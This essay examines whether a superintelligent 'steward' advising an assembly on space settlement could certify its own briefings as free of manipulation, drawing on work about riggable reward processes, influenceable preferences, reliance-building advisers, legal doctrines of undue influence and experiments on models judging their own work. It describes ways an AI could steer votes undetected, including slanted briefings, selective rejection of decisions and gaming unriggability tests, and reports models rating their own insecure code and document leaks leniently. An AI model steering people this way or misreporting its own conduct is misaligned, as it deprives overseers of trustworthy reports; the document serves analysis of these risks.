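Unriggable processes can also go badly wrong. In Armstrong and colleagues' chess example, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black, and its goal is for its own side to win. Before the toss, the agent can choose to swap the goals, so that it plays white but gets its reward if black wins, or the reverse. The chance that its goal is a win for white is one half whether or not it swaps, so the process is unriggable. But the agent will swap, because it is much easier to lose a game of chess on purpose than to win one, and so it ends up with the wrong goal every time.

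Something similar could happen to the assembly. Suppose a survey of the nearest star is equally likely to be favourable or unfavourable, and the members, left alone, would vote to settle after a favourable survey and to wait after an unfavourable one. After an unfavourable survey, few people would volunteer for the ships, so a vote to settle would be easy to carry out. The steward could therefore brief the members to reverse both votes. A vote to settle would still have an even chance, so an examiner who checked only whether the steward favoured one side on average would miss this. She would have to compare the votes with the survey results.

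The grid experiments include a milder case, where all four combinations of answers are equally likely. The standard agent asks the father because he is nearer, and expects to score 5.2. But the mother's answer is the correct one, and the parents disagree half the time, so the agent's true average is 2.45. The agent that makes the longer trip to the mother averages 5.0. A steward could make the same mistake without favouring either option if it consulted whichever group was easiest to reach.

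### The vote that nobody influenced

Armstrong and colleagues offer a way to make any such process uninfluenceable. If an agent is told to pursue the written goal that somebody put in an envelope an hour ago, it can't affect what that goal is. If it is told to pursue the goal that the envelope will contain in an hour, it can write the goal itself. Their method is to tell the agent to pursue the goal that the envelope *would* have contained in an hour if nobody had turned the agent on. The agent could still put its own message in the envelope, but that message would be no evidence of what people would have written without it.

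In the same way, the steward could follow the vote that the assembly would have held without a steward. It would then gain nothing from the winning briefing, since the briefing couldn't change that imaginary vote. The drawback is that people whom the steward never informed may decide badly. Suppose most members would vote to settle if they never heard that the shielding will probably fail. The steward would then have to launch the ships, even if it told the members about the shielding and they changed their minds.

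Under the envelope rule, the members' vote would also no longer decide anything. It would only be evidence of how they would have voted in other circumstances. Process-based deference was supposed to let people settle the question by deliberating about it. Under this rule, they might have a long and excellent discussion and reach a decision, and the steward might then tell them that they would have decided differently without it, a claim nobody else could easily check.

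The imaginary steward doesn't have to be switched off, however, because the mathematics works with any default policy that designers fix in advance. On the grid, the mother's answer was the correct one because the researchers had chosen "go to the mother" as the default. The organizers could therefore choose a default in which the steward hands over a standard briefing, written to rules they set before anyone predicted the vote. The members of the imaginary assembly would then know about the shielding if the rules required the briefing to cover it. This seems much better than silence, but the quality of the decision now depends on the default briefing, and choosing one brings back the problem of finding a baseline.

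Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that a process people can modify while it is running will almost certainly be riggable, so designers would have to settle a great deal in advance. This is a problem for deliberation, because a good assembly may decide halfway through that it has been asking the wrong question. The assembly is stuck with that question unless its members can change it, in which case the steward can try to influence how they change it.

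### Whose predictions count

The most serious difficulty is that honest information also changes the odds of each result. In the assembly's version of the prosecutor's case, the members never vote to wait if there are no studies. They sometimes vote to wait after studies that fully reveal the truth, and twice as often after the steward's slanted ones. A test based on votes would therefore count the process as riggable even when the steward can only choose between silence and telling the whole truth. But even the slanted studies would pass a test based on the members' average belief, which is the same in all three cases.

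The test on beliefs works this neatly only because the steward and the members start with the same probability. Usually the steward will know more. Suppose it is 99 per cent sure that a bridge is unsafe, while the people who use the bridge put the chance at 10 per cent. An engineer will inspect it and publish her verdict, which will be right 80 per cent of the time whether the bridge is safe or not. Users who reason correctly will raise their estimate to about 31 per cent if she says the bridge is unsafe, and lower it to about 3 per cent if she says it is safe. Given how likely they think each verdict is, they expect their estimate to stay at 10 per cent on average. But the steward expects her to say "unsafe", and predicts that their estimate will rise to about 25 per cent on average. If her verdict were right 95 per cent of the time, the steward would predict about 64 per cent, while the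 users would still expect 10 per cent.

*Information Validates the Prior* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2020) proves that this pattern is general. Someone who disagrees with you should expect honest information to move your opinion towards theirs, and to move it further if the information is better. You should expect the same information to move their opinion towards yours. The theorem requires some conditions on the two people's beliefs and the evidence, but these always hold for a question with two possible answers, such as whether a bridge is safe. As *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) points out, both predictions are subjective and only one of the two people can be right.

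Predictable influence isn't necessarily manipulation. A steward that warns people about the bridge can predict which way the warning will move them because it knows something they don't. If the test uses the steward's prior, arranging an inspection counts as steering and a better inspection counts as steering harder, so the steward could pass by keeping people ignorant. If the test uses the users' prior, the inspection passes, but so would a slanted briefing that they had no reason to suspect, because they wouldn't expect it to move them in any particular direction either.

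Using an outside auditor's prior instead doesn't solve the problem. If she knows much less than the steward, she will miss steering whose effects she couldn't have predicted. If she knows as much, she will also be able to predict the effect of an honest warning.

Kartik and colleagues' theorem suggests one narrow check. You should never expect honest evidence, on average, to push someone past your own opinion. Suppose the steward is 70 per cent confident that waiting is better, commissions a study whose result it doesn't yet know, and predicts that the published result will leave the members 85 per cent confident on average. Then it must expect them to misunderstand the study or reason badly about it, and it ought to correct them. The check doesn't help when the steward is choosing among facts it already has, and it also requires the steward to give the certifier honest figures.

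Another response is to define the result as what people ultimately want, rather than whether they will cross the bridge. The steward could then warn them without affecting the result, but this again fails for members who form their values during the briefings.

### Removing the motive

Designers could try to build a steward that has nothing to gain from changing the members' opinions, instead of testing the result. They would have to address the causal path from its actions through those opinions to its reward. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) point out in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* that an agent can have such a motive only if its causal diagram contains a path of this kind, though the path doesn't prove that the agent has the motive.

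In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) propose a way to block the path. They first mark part of the world as *delicate*, meaning that its ideal state is hard to specify and deliberate action can easily harm it. A person's political beliefs might be an example. They then train the agent to maximize only the effects its actions have by other routes. To calculate its reward, they assume that the delicate part develops as it would have if the agent had taken some default action.

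Their simplest example is an agent that wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The short path is worth 10 points and the long path is worth 1, but a person is standing on the short path. An ordinary agent pushes the person into a river and takes the short path. The new agent calculates its reward as if the person were still standing there, so it gains nothing by pushing them and takes the long path. But if the person falls into the river for some other reason, the agent will use the short path.

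In the assembly, this method would calculate the steward's reward as if the members' opinions had developed under a default briefing. The steward would then have no reason to write the winning briefing, but it would also have no reason to explain the shielding well, since a good explanation helps only by changing what the members believe. Designers would have to reward good explanations separately, perhaps by testing the members' understanding of both options, and that would give the steward another way to increase its reward by influencing what the members think.

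*The Veto Variable* (2026), a paper about people's power to override an AI, runs into the same problem. Honest influence and manipulation both affect the final outcome through the person's use of the override, so finding a path through the override doesn't show which one occurred. The paper concludes that a test must look at particular paths. Even such a test only classifies a possible channel, so someone must separately establish whether the system can use that channel and would gain from it. For the assembly, designers would have to separate a path through understanding from one through manipulation. If an explanation of the risks also changes what a member cares about, it isn't clear which path it took.

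Farquhar and colleagues note that removing a motive doesn't remove the influence. They tested their method in a simulation where users became more interested in whatever topics a recommendation system showed them. The method slowed the drift in users' preferences without meaningfully reducing the system's accuracy, but it didn't stop the drift, and some occurred even when the recommendations were random. The method is safe only if the delicate part is also *stable*, meaning that unplanned side effects are unlikely to do harm, and they think this is hard to prove. They suggest that political opinions may be fairly stable because people already face pressure from many directions. An assembly that gets nearly everything it knows from one steward lacks this protection.

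An outside examiner would also find the calculation hard to check. For effects that unfold over more than one step, experiments alone can't show how much influence travelled by each path, so the examiner would need a simulation or further assumptions. A good enough simulation of the assembly would probably have to come from the steward.

*MONA* (2025) describes a more limited method, in which an agent optimizes one step at a time and is rewarded partly for an overseer's approval of that step. The paper shows this removes the agent's incentive to control later states, but not its incentive to control the current one. A steward trained this way would have no motive to run a campaign lasting several months, though it could still have a motive to slant today's answer.

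### Preferences that the steward can change

In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) drop the assumption that a person has one fixed set of preferences for the AI to learn. They model a person whose way of judging outcomes can change, partly because of what the AI does. They say that an AI influences someone if her preferences develop differently than they would have if the AI had done nothing.

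In one example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories. He scores the first exposure at −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who scores each later exposure at +100. An AI that maximizes the total of Bob's scores will convert him if it plans at least three steps ahead. Before the change, Bob would want the AI never to show him such material, and afterwards he would want it always to do so, so no policy is best by both standards.

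We can't determine which version of Bob to listen to from the scores and probabilities alone. Carroll and colleagues point out that a different story with the same mathematical structure can make the influence seem desirable. Bob might be a student who hates his first statistics lesson and comes to love the subject. A test that used only the scores and probabilities would have to treat the lessons and the conspiracy theories alike.

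"AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions" compares eight objectives that an AI could have in this situation, and finds that each either permits bad influence or is too cautious to be useful. If the AI serves the preferences that people end up with, it has a reason to change them. If it serves their original preferences, it may lock those in. It may even change people in order to satisfy those original preferences, as when it pushes a man who dreams of being a poet into a life he then dislikes. If it is forbidden to alter how preferences would have developed, it can't do anything in most of the examples. Planning over a shorter period doesn't solve the problem either, because some kinds of influence, such as clickbait, bring an immediate reward.

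The most promising of the eight for a certifier is probably *unambiguous desirability*. It allows the AI to influence a person only if its conduct would be at least as good as doing nothing according to every set of preferences she could come to have. This might permit the warning about the shielding. A member who longs to settle and one who would rather wait both want the ships to arrive, so both should welcome the warning. It might rule out a moving speech about the unity of humankind, because only one of them would welcome it. Unlike the test for rigging, it doesn't rule out a warning just because the steward can predict its effect.

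However, the rule becomes stricter as the AI becomes more capable. It covers every set of preferences the AI could bring about, and a more persuasive steward could bring about more of them. If the steward could turn a member into someone who resents all advice, that possible person also has a veto over the warning. Carroll and colleagues accept that in many settings doing nothing may be the only conduct that passes. For the assembly, this would mean no briefing, and if the ships can't leave without a certified vote, they would also have to wait.

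Later work looks at how influence builds up over time. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) treats a limit on influence as one of several constraints on an AI that helps form people's preferences, and argues that the more influence a system has, the stricter the requirements should be. In *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, Oberman (2026) models an adviser that can only talk, and shows why certifying the adviser's influence once, at the start, may not be enough.

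In his model, a person follows the advice some fraction of the time, which he calls ε, and otherwise does what she would have done anyway. Each message can increase her reliance, and reliance fades if the adviser stops encouraging it:

ε(next) = (1 − δ) · ε + η · (1 − ε)

Here η is how strongly the message builds reliance and δ is how fast reliance fades. With η at 0.1 and δ at 0.02, a person who starts by following the advice 10 per cent of the time will follow it about 63 per cent of the time after ten rounds. The adviser could cause this increase by recommending only what the person already planned to do, so a certifier who checked how far each message moved the person from their plan would find nothing wrong.

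Whether an adviser that seeks approval builds reliance depends on how long the relationship lasts. In one of Oberman's examples, the best strategy never includes building reliance if a session has fifteen rounds, but does if it has sixteen. A limit on influence certified at the start doesn't account for this effect of length. He finds that an outside cap on reliance limits how much control the person can lose, and that resetting memory often enough removes the adviser's incentive to build reliance, but neither undoes the steering that has already happened. An assembly could apply this by meeting in short sessions with a steward that keeps no memory between them, though members who have relied on the steward all their lives would arrive with a high ε.

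Oberman measures a person's power by what she can still secure whatever the adviser says, so there is no need to predict the advice or establish whether the adviser means well. But his results cover only people who either follow advice or ignore it. They leave out people who use advice to work out a different option, as members who are deliberating well would constantly do. For example, a driver told to turn left might infer that there is traffic ahead and work out a third route.

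## Why judging one's own influence is unreliable

Most of the tests so far need information that only the steward can supply, such as its forecast of how a briefing will influence the assembly or its reasons for choosing that briefing. It would be simplest for the steward to apply the tests itself, since it knows the most about its own conduct and, if it means well, does not want to deceive anyone. This is *self-review*, judging the quality of work one has contributed to. Self-review can fail for three reasons, of which good intentions remove at most the first: the reviewer has an interest in the result, the reviewer shares the error that spoiled the work, or nobody else can check the verdict even when it is right.

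They may not remove all of that. A steward that wants nothing for itself can still care whether the ships leave, because meaning well includes caring what happens to the civilization. But even if it wants an accurate certificate more than any particular outcome of the vote, self-review would still have the other two faults.

### Sharing the error

Suppose the members ask whether a colony would survive. The steward takes this to mean whether anyone would be alive there in three hundred years, and gives a careful and correct answer. Many of the members wanted to know whether the colony would remain recognizably part of their civilization, so they vote based on an answer to a different question. When the steward reviews the deliberation, it finds that the briefing covered survival. Rereading the briefing more carefully wouldn't help, because the steward would still misunderstand what the members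 were asking.

Suppose a misunderstanding like this enters 10 in every 100 briefings, and that neither an independent reviewer nor the steward ever rejects a good briefing. An independent reviewer who misses one in ten of the faulty briefings passes 91 briefings, of which one is faulty. Her approval should therefore reduce a member's doubt about a briefing from 10 per cent to about 1 per cent. A steward that shares the misunderstanding may pass all 100, in which case its approval should leave the member's doubt at 10 per cent.

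Adding reviewers helps only if their errors differ. If the steward misses one faulty briefing in ten, adding two independent reviewers with the same miss rate would reduce the share that gets through to one in a thousand, while ten copies of the steward might still let through 10 per cent. Most real reviewers would fall in between. Adding one reviewer who shared the steward's misunderstanding half the time, and otherwise missed one in ten, would reduce the share to 5.5 per cent. A human reviewer who learned from the steward what a good briefing looks like could easily share its errors this often.

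A more capable steward would misunderstand people less often, perhaps in only one briefing in a thousand. People might reasonably accept that risk. But they would be relying on how well the steward writes briefings, because its review would still catch none of the bad ones.

### Experiments on models judging their own work

Current language models judge their own work leniently in some settings. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had ten models rate actions for correctness or risk in tasks such as repairing software and handling email. Sometimes the user presented an action to a model in a fresh conversation, and sometimes the same action appeared in the conversation as something the model had just done. Since the action was the same, any difference in the ratings had to come from how the researchers presented it.

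The clearest results concern software, because researchers can run a program's tests to find out whether a repair works. When models rated repairs in a fresh conversation, they rated a randomly chosen working repair above a randomly chosen failing one about 99 per cent of the time. This fell to 89 per cent when they wrote and rated a repair in the same reply, and to 92 per cent when they gave the rating in their next reply. The models inflated their ratings mostly for repairs that failed, which are the ones a reviewer most needs to catch.

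The team also planted comments in the software that led the models to write insecure repairs. In one setting, a model was about five times as likely to approve such a repair when it appeared as the model's own. Another test used a simulated office where a model could leak confidential documents by email. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of a real leak at 9 or 10 out of 10 in a fresh conversation, but at 0 when the leak was its own. Large differences in the other direction were five to ten times rarer.

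Telling a model that it had written a repair typically changed its average rating by less than half a point. The bias appeared when the repair was already part of the model's side of the conversation. In the software test, the bias was much weaker if another model had actually written the repair, and the ratings were then as accurate as in a fresh conversation. An examiner who tested the steward on a fixed set of sample briefings could therefore judge it an excellent reviewer and miss its leniency towards briefings it had just written. Letting one of the models reason at greater length brought no consistent improvement.

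Khullar and colleagues point out that developers can avoid this failure fairly easily by moving the work to a new conversation. A steward could likewise have a fresh copy of itself review its briefing. That should remove the leniency that comes from having just written it, but the copy would probably misunderstand the question about survival in the same way.

*Beyond the Surface* (2025) tested whether two models that reason step by step before answering prefer their own answers to those of other models. Both rated their own answers more highly than the reference judgments did. One of them, QwQ-32B, gave very good answers but still slightly overrated them. The bias wasn't necessarily smaller than in a comparable model that doesn't reason this way.

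A strong model may also prefer its own answers because they are better. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a test of model judges in several languages, tries to separate favouritism from merit. It measures how much more a judge favours a related model than human raters do, then subtracts the same figure for six control judges. The remainder is a preference that neither the human raters nor the control judges share.

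Favouritism is also easy to confuse with shared error. A model that gets a question wrong will probably approve its own wrong answer, but it might also approve the same answer from another source. This may partly explain why Chen and colleagues (2025), whom Khullar and colleagues cite, found that self-preference harms a model's judgments disproportionately when the model is wrong. But shared error can't explain everything, because Tsui and colleagues (2025), whom they also cite, found that models corrected errors from outside sources but failed to correct identical errors in their own output.

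These experiments show that a system can misjudge its own work without any plan to deceive, so an honest steward isn't automatically a reliable reviewer. They don't show that a superintelligence would judge itself leniently. The models tested were far weaker than a steward would be. Khullar and colleagues also used simple tasks and no long conversations, whereas the steward would talk to the assembly for months. The researchers suggest that the bias comes from training models to behave as coherent agents, so a steward with different training might not have it. A superintelligence might also know about the bias and correct for it.

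### A verdict that nobody can check

Khullar and colleagues could tell that leniency had made the models' reviews less accurate because they could run the software's tests to see which repairs worked. Nobody has a similar test for whether a vote was free of manipulation. An examiner could still have the steward rate the same briefing twice, once as its own work and once in a fresh conversation, and a difference would reveal some leniency. But two matching ratings could both be wrong, so a steward that was consistently too lenient might keep issuing certificates indefinitely without anyone finding out.

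Even a steward that had no interest in the result and made no errors would have trouble proving this to others. Suppose a member thinks it 80 per cent likely that the steward didn't steer the vote. If the steward would issue a certificate either way, seeing one shouldn't change her estimate. If she believed that a steward that had steered the vote would withhold the certificate half the time, seeing one should raise her estimate to about 89 per cent. A certificate is therefore evidence only if people have reason to think the steward would have withheld it from a bad deliberation. A steward that shares the error in a deliberation would still issue the certificate, because it wouldn't know that anything was wrong.

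The steward could earn some trust by rejecting votes whose outcome it favoured, since a biased reviewer would be less likely to do this. But a steward that cared most about one vote could reject several minor ones to build a reputation for fairness. Even a sincere rejection shows only that the steward isn't favouring its own side, not that it understands the members.

### Steering with the certificate

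The steward can also influence decisions through certification alone. Suppose its briefings are faultless, but it leans towards settlement and orders a new deliberation whenever it rejects a decision. Half of sound deliberations favour settlement, and the steward wrongly rejects 10 per cent of these and 40 per cent of the rest. Out of a hundred sound deliberations, it certifies 45 decisions for settlement and 30 against, so 60 per cent of the certified decisions favour settlement. The repeat deliberations divide in the same way, so they don't change this share.

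Every one of those certified decisions is sound, so an examiner who studied only them would miss the steward's mistakes, which are all among the decisions it discarded.

If the steward rejects every decision against settlement until a third and final round, settlement loses only if three deliberations in a row go against it. When each deliberation is equally likely to go either way, that happens one time in eight, so settlement wins 87.5 per cent of the time. If settlement would win only 30 per cent of single deliberations, this rule raises its chance to about 66 per cent.

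These figures assume that each round is independent of the last. If the same members met every time, they would probably vote much the same way, and the steward would gain less from repetition. If every sound deliberation would reach the same result, rejecting one could only delay that result. But each new assembly would know that a trusted authority had found the last vote against settlement unsound, and if each rejection made a vote for settlement 10 percentage points more likely in the next round, settlement would win 94 per cent of the time.

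The steward might produce the same bias in good faith by running more checks on votes that surprise it. Suppose each check has a 2.5 per cent chance of raising a false alarm, and one alarm is enough to reject a decision. If the steward runs four checks on decisions it agrees with and twenty on decisions it doesn't, it will wrongly reject about 10 per cent of the first group and 40 per cent of the second. It could defend each check, and a member who complained would seem to be asking for a less thorough review.

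Outsiders would struggle to notice this bias from the steward's record. If the steward ruled on twenty sound decisions, ten on each side, these rates would lead it to reject about one decision for settlement and four against. But a steward that rejected five of the twenty at random would produce a gap at least that wide about 30 per cent of the time. An examiner would need many more decisions to be confident that the steward was biased, and the assembly may vote on leaving Earth only once.

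### How accountants handle self-review

Accounting firms have this problem when they audit figures they helped prepare. The international ethics board for accountants (IESBA, 2025) defines a *self-review threat* as the danger that an accountant won't properly evaluate an earlier judgment or activity, her own or a colleague's, that she now relies on. Its code of ethics lists this separately from a self-interest threat, so an accountant with no stake in the result can still face it. The board also notes in the code that bias may be unconscious.

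It also requires auditors to be independent in mind and in appearance. An auditor lacks independence in appearance if a reasonable and informed third party would probably conclude that something had compromised her integrity, objectivity or scepticism. She might fail this requirement even if she is perfectly objective. An honest steward whose verdict nobody can check faces a fairly similar difficulty.

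An accountant who faces an unacceptable threat must remove its cause, apply a safeguard or decline the work. The rules are stricter for audits of public interest entities, such as listed companies. A draft revision from APESB (2021), the Australian standard-setter, describes a general ban on giving these audit clients other services that create a self-review threat. According to IRBA's *Prohibition List for PIE Audit Clients*, a summary by the South African regulator, a service might create this threat whether or not its result is material (large enough to matter), and the bans still apply if the firm uses technology to provide the service. By this standard, the steward couldn't certify any deliberation it had briefed, even if the briefing was minor or delivered by a separate program.

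The comparison fails when someone has to apply the test. The reasonable and informed third party in IESBA's code weighs everything the accountant knows or should know, and has enough knowledge and experience to evaluate her conclusions. Plenty of people could do this for an audit, but under extreme asymmetry nobody could do it for the steward, which would have to imagine the third party's verdict itself. The steward may also be harder to replace if it declines the work. A company can usually hire another audit firm of similar skill, but there may be no other reviewer as capable as the steward.

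### What English law presumes about influence

English courts have had to decide when one person's trust in another should make them suspicious. The leading case is the House of Lords' *Royal Bank of Scotland v. Etridge (AP)* (2001), usually known as *Etridge (No 2)*. The Lords decided eight appeals involving wives who had used their share of the family home to secure debts of their husbands or their husbands' companies. The wives later claimed that they had signed under their husbands' undue influence. In law, this is a misuse of influence that can occur without any threat or specific act of persuasion.

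In some relationships, including doctor and patient, trustee and beneficiary, and solicitor and client, courts conclusively presume that one person had influence over the other. Marriage isn't one of them, so a wife has to show that she placed trust in her husband. Courts don't presume that the stronger party abused this influence, but if ordinary motives don't readily explain a transaction between them, the stronger party has to produce evidence that it was proper. The worse the transaction is for the weaker party, the more convincing that evidence must be.

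A steward that advised a whole civilization and managed its affairs would seem to belong on this list. The law would then presume that the steward had influence, which is much more cautious than letting it certify itself. But the rule requires an explanation only for transactions that look strange. As Lord Nicholls wrote in the main opinion, it would be absurd to presume undue influence behind every Christmas present from a child to a parent. A vote to wait fifty years looks prudent, so a steward that had steered the assembly towards waiting might never have to explain anything.

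When a vote does call for an explanation, a court must be able to tell a good one from a bad one. A judge can do this when a husband says that his wife was keen to invest in his business. But a superintelligence could probably explain almost any vote convincingly, whether or not it had steered the voters, so requiring an explanation would test its persuasiveness more than its conduct.

A solicitor can usually make sure that a wife understands what she is signing, but she may understand it and still be acting under her husband's influence. The Court of Appeal had said that a solicitor must satisfy himself that his client was free of improper influence. The House of Lords thought this went too far, because solicitors are "not equipped to carry out such an exercise in any really worthwhile way". They usually lack the evidence, the work would be expensive, and the questions would outrage many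 wives. The solicitor therefore confirms only that he has explained the documents and the risks to the wife without her husband present. She decides whether to sign, even if he thinks it unwise, but he should stop acting for her if she is obviously being gravely wronged.

The judges doubted that a trained professional could confirm that nobody else had influenced a single client. The steward would have to certify much more than this, because it would be confirming that it had not improperly influenced an entire assembly itself.

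The solicitor may also act for the husband, provided this creates no conflict of duty or interest. The House of Lords accepted that he might then give the wife's interests a lower priority, "perhaps unconsciously". But a separate solicitor would cost more, and some wives would prefer one they already knew. The judges relied on the solicitor's duty to the wife alone when he advises her. This comes close to trusting his good intentions, but if he advises her badly, she can sue him, and a judge can assess what he told her. Few people could assess the steward's advice in this way.

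The solicitor also needs financial information from the bank before he can advise the wife. An independent adviser to the assembly would similarly need facts about the ships and the colonies, and would probably have to get them from the steward. The judges quoted an older opinion that independent advice should come from outside "the suspected atmosphere". Such an adviser might be hard to find in a civilization that the steward had looked after for generations.

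### The right to be unwise

The *Mental Capacity Act 2005* mainly guards against false rejection. It presumes that people can make their own decisions, and under its rules an unwise decision doesn't show incapacity. According to its official notes, this protects choices that others find irrational or eccentric. The Act's test for capacity is close to process-based deference, since it depends on whether the person can understand the relevant information, retain it, use or weigh it, and communicate a decision.

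The court in a judgment in 39 Essex Chambers' *Mental Capacity Case* warns that considering the merits of refusing life-saving treatment when assessing capacity risks discrimination. *When mental capacity becomes an issue in medical practice*, a letter to the BMJ, cites some evidence that medical professionals are less inclined to follow patients' wishes that they disagree with. It says that whether the patient agrees with a course of action should play no part in assessing capacity. A doctor who examines capacity closely only when a patient refuses treatment is like the steward that runs four checks on some votes and twenty on others.

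The test is hard to apply to the assembly because someone must decide what a member has to understand. Under the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, a person can pass if she understands an explanation given in a form that suits her, such as simple language. This is sensible for a patient, because another doctor can check whether the explanation left out anything important. But if the steward writes the explanation, a member who passes has shown only that she understood the steward's version. If members instead have to understand everything the steward considers relevant, they will all fail, and the steward could overrule them without calling any decision unwise.

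The Act also doesn't cover whether someone has steered the decision. A fully capable person can act under undue influence, so English law can presume both that a patient has capacity and that her doctor has influence over her. A certifier would need both presumptions, the first to protect members who disagree with the steward and the second to protect those who may agree with it for the wrong reasons. Someone other than the steward has to be able to weigh the evidence that would rebut either presumption.

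### Rousseau's lawgiver and tutor

In *The Social Contract* (1762), Jean-Jacques Rousseau asks who could design the first laws of a new people. He says the task calls for a superior intelligence that understands all human passions but feels none of them, and that cares about people's happiness although its own doesn't depend on them. Such a lawgiver would be about as free of self-interest as anyone could be, but Rousseau still denies it the right to make law. It can draft laws, but only the people can enact them, by a free vote.

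But Rousseau also expects the lawgiver to change the people who will vote, almost to the point of changing human nature. To recognize good laws, people would already need the public spirit that only good laws can give them. They keep their right to vote, and the lawgiver can't force them to accept the laws, but they can't yet follow the reasons for them. So Rousseau has the lawgiver "persuade without convincing", giving them a different reason to vote yes by claiming that the laws come from the gods.

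Rousseau approved of two precautions against a lawgiver's self-interest. Lycurgus gave up his throne before he gave Sparta its laws, and many Greek cities had foreigners draft theirs. These precautions wouldn't correct an honest mistake about what a people needs. Rousseau also knew that an impostor can bribe an oracle, and he thought that only real wisdom makes laws last. Lasting laws would be some evidence of a good lawgiver, but that evidence would arrive generations after the vote, too late for a decision about ships that can't be called back.

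In *Emile*, published the same year, Rousseau describes a tutor who rarely gives orders but arranges what happens to the boy so that he wants to do what the tutor has planned. When Emile asks what use astronomy is, the tutor takes him for a walk and pretends to be lost, so that the boy has to find the way home by the sun. Rousseau advises letting the pupil always believe he is the master while the tutor really is. He says no subjection is as complete as one that keeps the appearance of freedom.

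At the end of the book, Emile, who is about to become a father, asks the tutor to go on advising and governing him. The tutor could cite this request as proof that he had always respected his pupil's will, but a tutor who had only made his pupil docile would probably hear the same request. Emile can't tell which kind of tutor he had from his own feelings, because the tutor shaped those too, and the tutor's opinion of his own work has all the faults of self-review. Other adults could judge the tutor's work, because they know about as much as he does. Emile might be able to judge it himself if he read Rousseau's book and learned that the tutor had known the way home. The members of the assembly, however, could read everything the steward had written about them and still not know enough to judge what it had done.

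## Whether any deliberation the steward informs can pass

So far the difficulty has been finding out whether the steward steered a vote. A more sceptical argument says that there is nothing to find out, because a steward that can predict people well enough manipulates them whatever it tells them. It runs as follows:

1. The steward can foresee what people would decide after each presentation it could give them, including silence.
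2. It has to choose one of these presentations.
3. So its choice of presentation settles what they decide.
4. If someone else's choice settles a decision, the decision is not free of manipulation.
5. So no deliberation that the steward informs is free of manipulation.

A commenter on an online forum made an early version of this *impossibility argument*, claiming that anyone who can reliably predict how you will act on their answers unavoidably manipulates you. On that view, an AI manipulates people even by using slides instead of plain text, if it knows that they would respond differently. The argument applies even if the steward wants no particular result and says nothing false. If it is sound, an honest steward with no opinion about space settlement fails the test, just like the one that wrote the winning briefing.

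### What the steward can foresee

Premise 1 may be too strong. AI Impacts' *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* argues that there are ceilings on what even unlimited intelligence can do, such as how well it can predict the human brain. In a chaotic system, tiny measurement errors grow until long-range forecasts are useless. A commenter on the paper's LessWrong version replied that the same sensitivity makes such a system easy to steer, so anyone who can influence it even slightly, and who measures and models it precisely enough, could largely control it as far ahead as they like. It may be impossible to measure and model a living brain that precisely, but the steward probably doesn't need to.

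The steward only has to predict the total to foresee the result of a vote. Suppose each of the assembly's hundred members has a 48 per cent chance of voting to wait after one briefing and a 56 per cent chance after another, and that they decide independently. The steward can hardly predict any one member's vote, yet the chance of a majority for waiting is about 31 per cent after the first briefing and 87 per cent after the second. With a thousand members, the chances would be about 10 per cent and almost 100 per cent. Members who talk to one another don't decide independently, so a real assembly would probably be harder to predict. The argument would then hold only in a weaker form, in which the steward's choice of briefing changes the odds of each decision without settling it.

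People might try to escape by defying the forecast. The LessWrong post *Superintelligence Can't Solve the Problem of Deciding What You'll Do* considers a superintelligence that shows you a formal proof of what you will do. You can ignore the proof and do something else. But one commenter pointed out that a manipulator has no reason to show you its proof, and that if it had to show you one, it could look for a proof whose prediction comes true when you read it.

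For an assembly, a forecast that stays accurate once published may be easy to find. Suppose 60 members would vote to wait if the steward published no forecast, but for every five votes above fifty that it predicts for waiting, one of them switches to settling. If it predicts 60, only 58 will vote to wait. If it predicts 58, about 58 will, so that forecast is accurate. A whole assembly usually can't make every published forecast wrong, the way one person can by always doing the opposite of what is predicted for her.

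### Whether the steward has to choose the result

Premise 2 is true, but the steward doesn't have to choose a presentation by its result. It could follow a rule, such as presenting the most likely risk first. It would then use the same order even if that order led to the opposite vote.

The obvious reply is that the steward can also foresee what each rule would lead to, so choosing a rule still means choosing a result. The reply is strong if the steward writes the rule for this one vote. It is much weaker if the steward adopted the rule years ago for ten thousand different decisions, because a rule written to favour waiting in this vote would distort thousands of other briefings that the steward had no reason to distort. The reply fails if the members wrote the rule without the steward's help, though they might find that hard to do well.

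The steward could also draw lots among several fair briefings. It wouldn't know which decision would result, but it would know the odds, and it would control them if it chose which briefings went into the draw. If nine out of ten briefings would lead to a vote to wait, the draw gives waiting a 90 per cent chance.

Or the steward could refrain from predicting the vote. One design for a question-answering AI does something similar by scoring the system only on answers that nobody reads, so that it gains nothing by considering how readers will react. A steward built this way couldn't notice that a briefing was about to start a panic. It might still foresee the result, because knowing the members well enough to explain radiation to them would give it a fair idea of how they will then vote.

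### Predicting a decision and making it

The step to premise 3 works only if different presentations lead to different decisions. If every fair briefing would produce a vote to wait, the steward's choice among them does not determine the outcome. An unfair briefing might have produced a vote to settle, but it would be odd to say that the steward determined the outcome by briefing fairly.

When fair briefings do lead to different votes, it is less clear who decides. *Superintelligence Can’t Solve the Problem of Deciding What You’ll Do* argues that the person still does. It compares a person to a program whose source code someone erased after compiling it into machine code. The machine code still behaves as it does because of what the source code meant. Similarly, a superintelligence might predict your decision better than you can, but its prediction depends on how you decide.

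Several commenters disagreed. One said that if an AI controls the context in which he decides and always gets the decision it aims for, the immediate cause of his action is inside him but the ultimate cause isn't. Another said that whoever lights the stove under a kettle boils the water, even though nobody directs how the heat moves through it.

The kettle comparison leaves out the members' part in the vote. The steward chooses which briefing they get, but the result also depends on how they would respond to each possible briefing, which is up to them. Water boils for anyone who heats it, whereas there may be votes that no accurate briefing could get from this assembly. The more results the steward could get by choosing the briefing, the more it decides the vote and the less the members do. Premise 3 can therefore be true of one vote and false of another, so the argument does not show that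 *no* deliberation passes.

### Foreseeing an effect and aiming at it

Premise 4 is false as stated. Someone who warns you that a bridge is unsafe may determine whether you cross it without manipulating you.

We usually think that knowingly causing a result is less bad than aiming at it, though a defender of the argument could say that the two are equally bad. A dentist knows that a filling will hurt, but she doesn't drill in order to hurt anyone and would gladly use a painless drill. Likewise, a steward can know that explaining the shielding will change votes without explaining it for that purpose.

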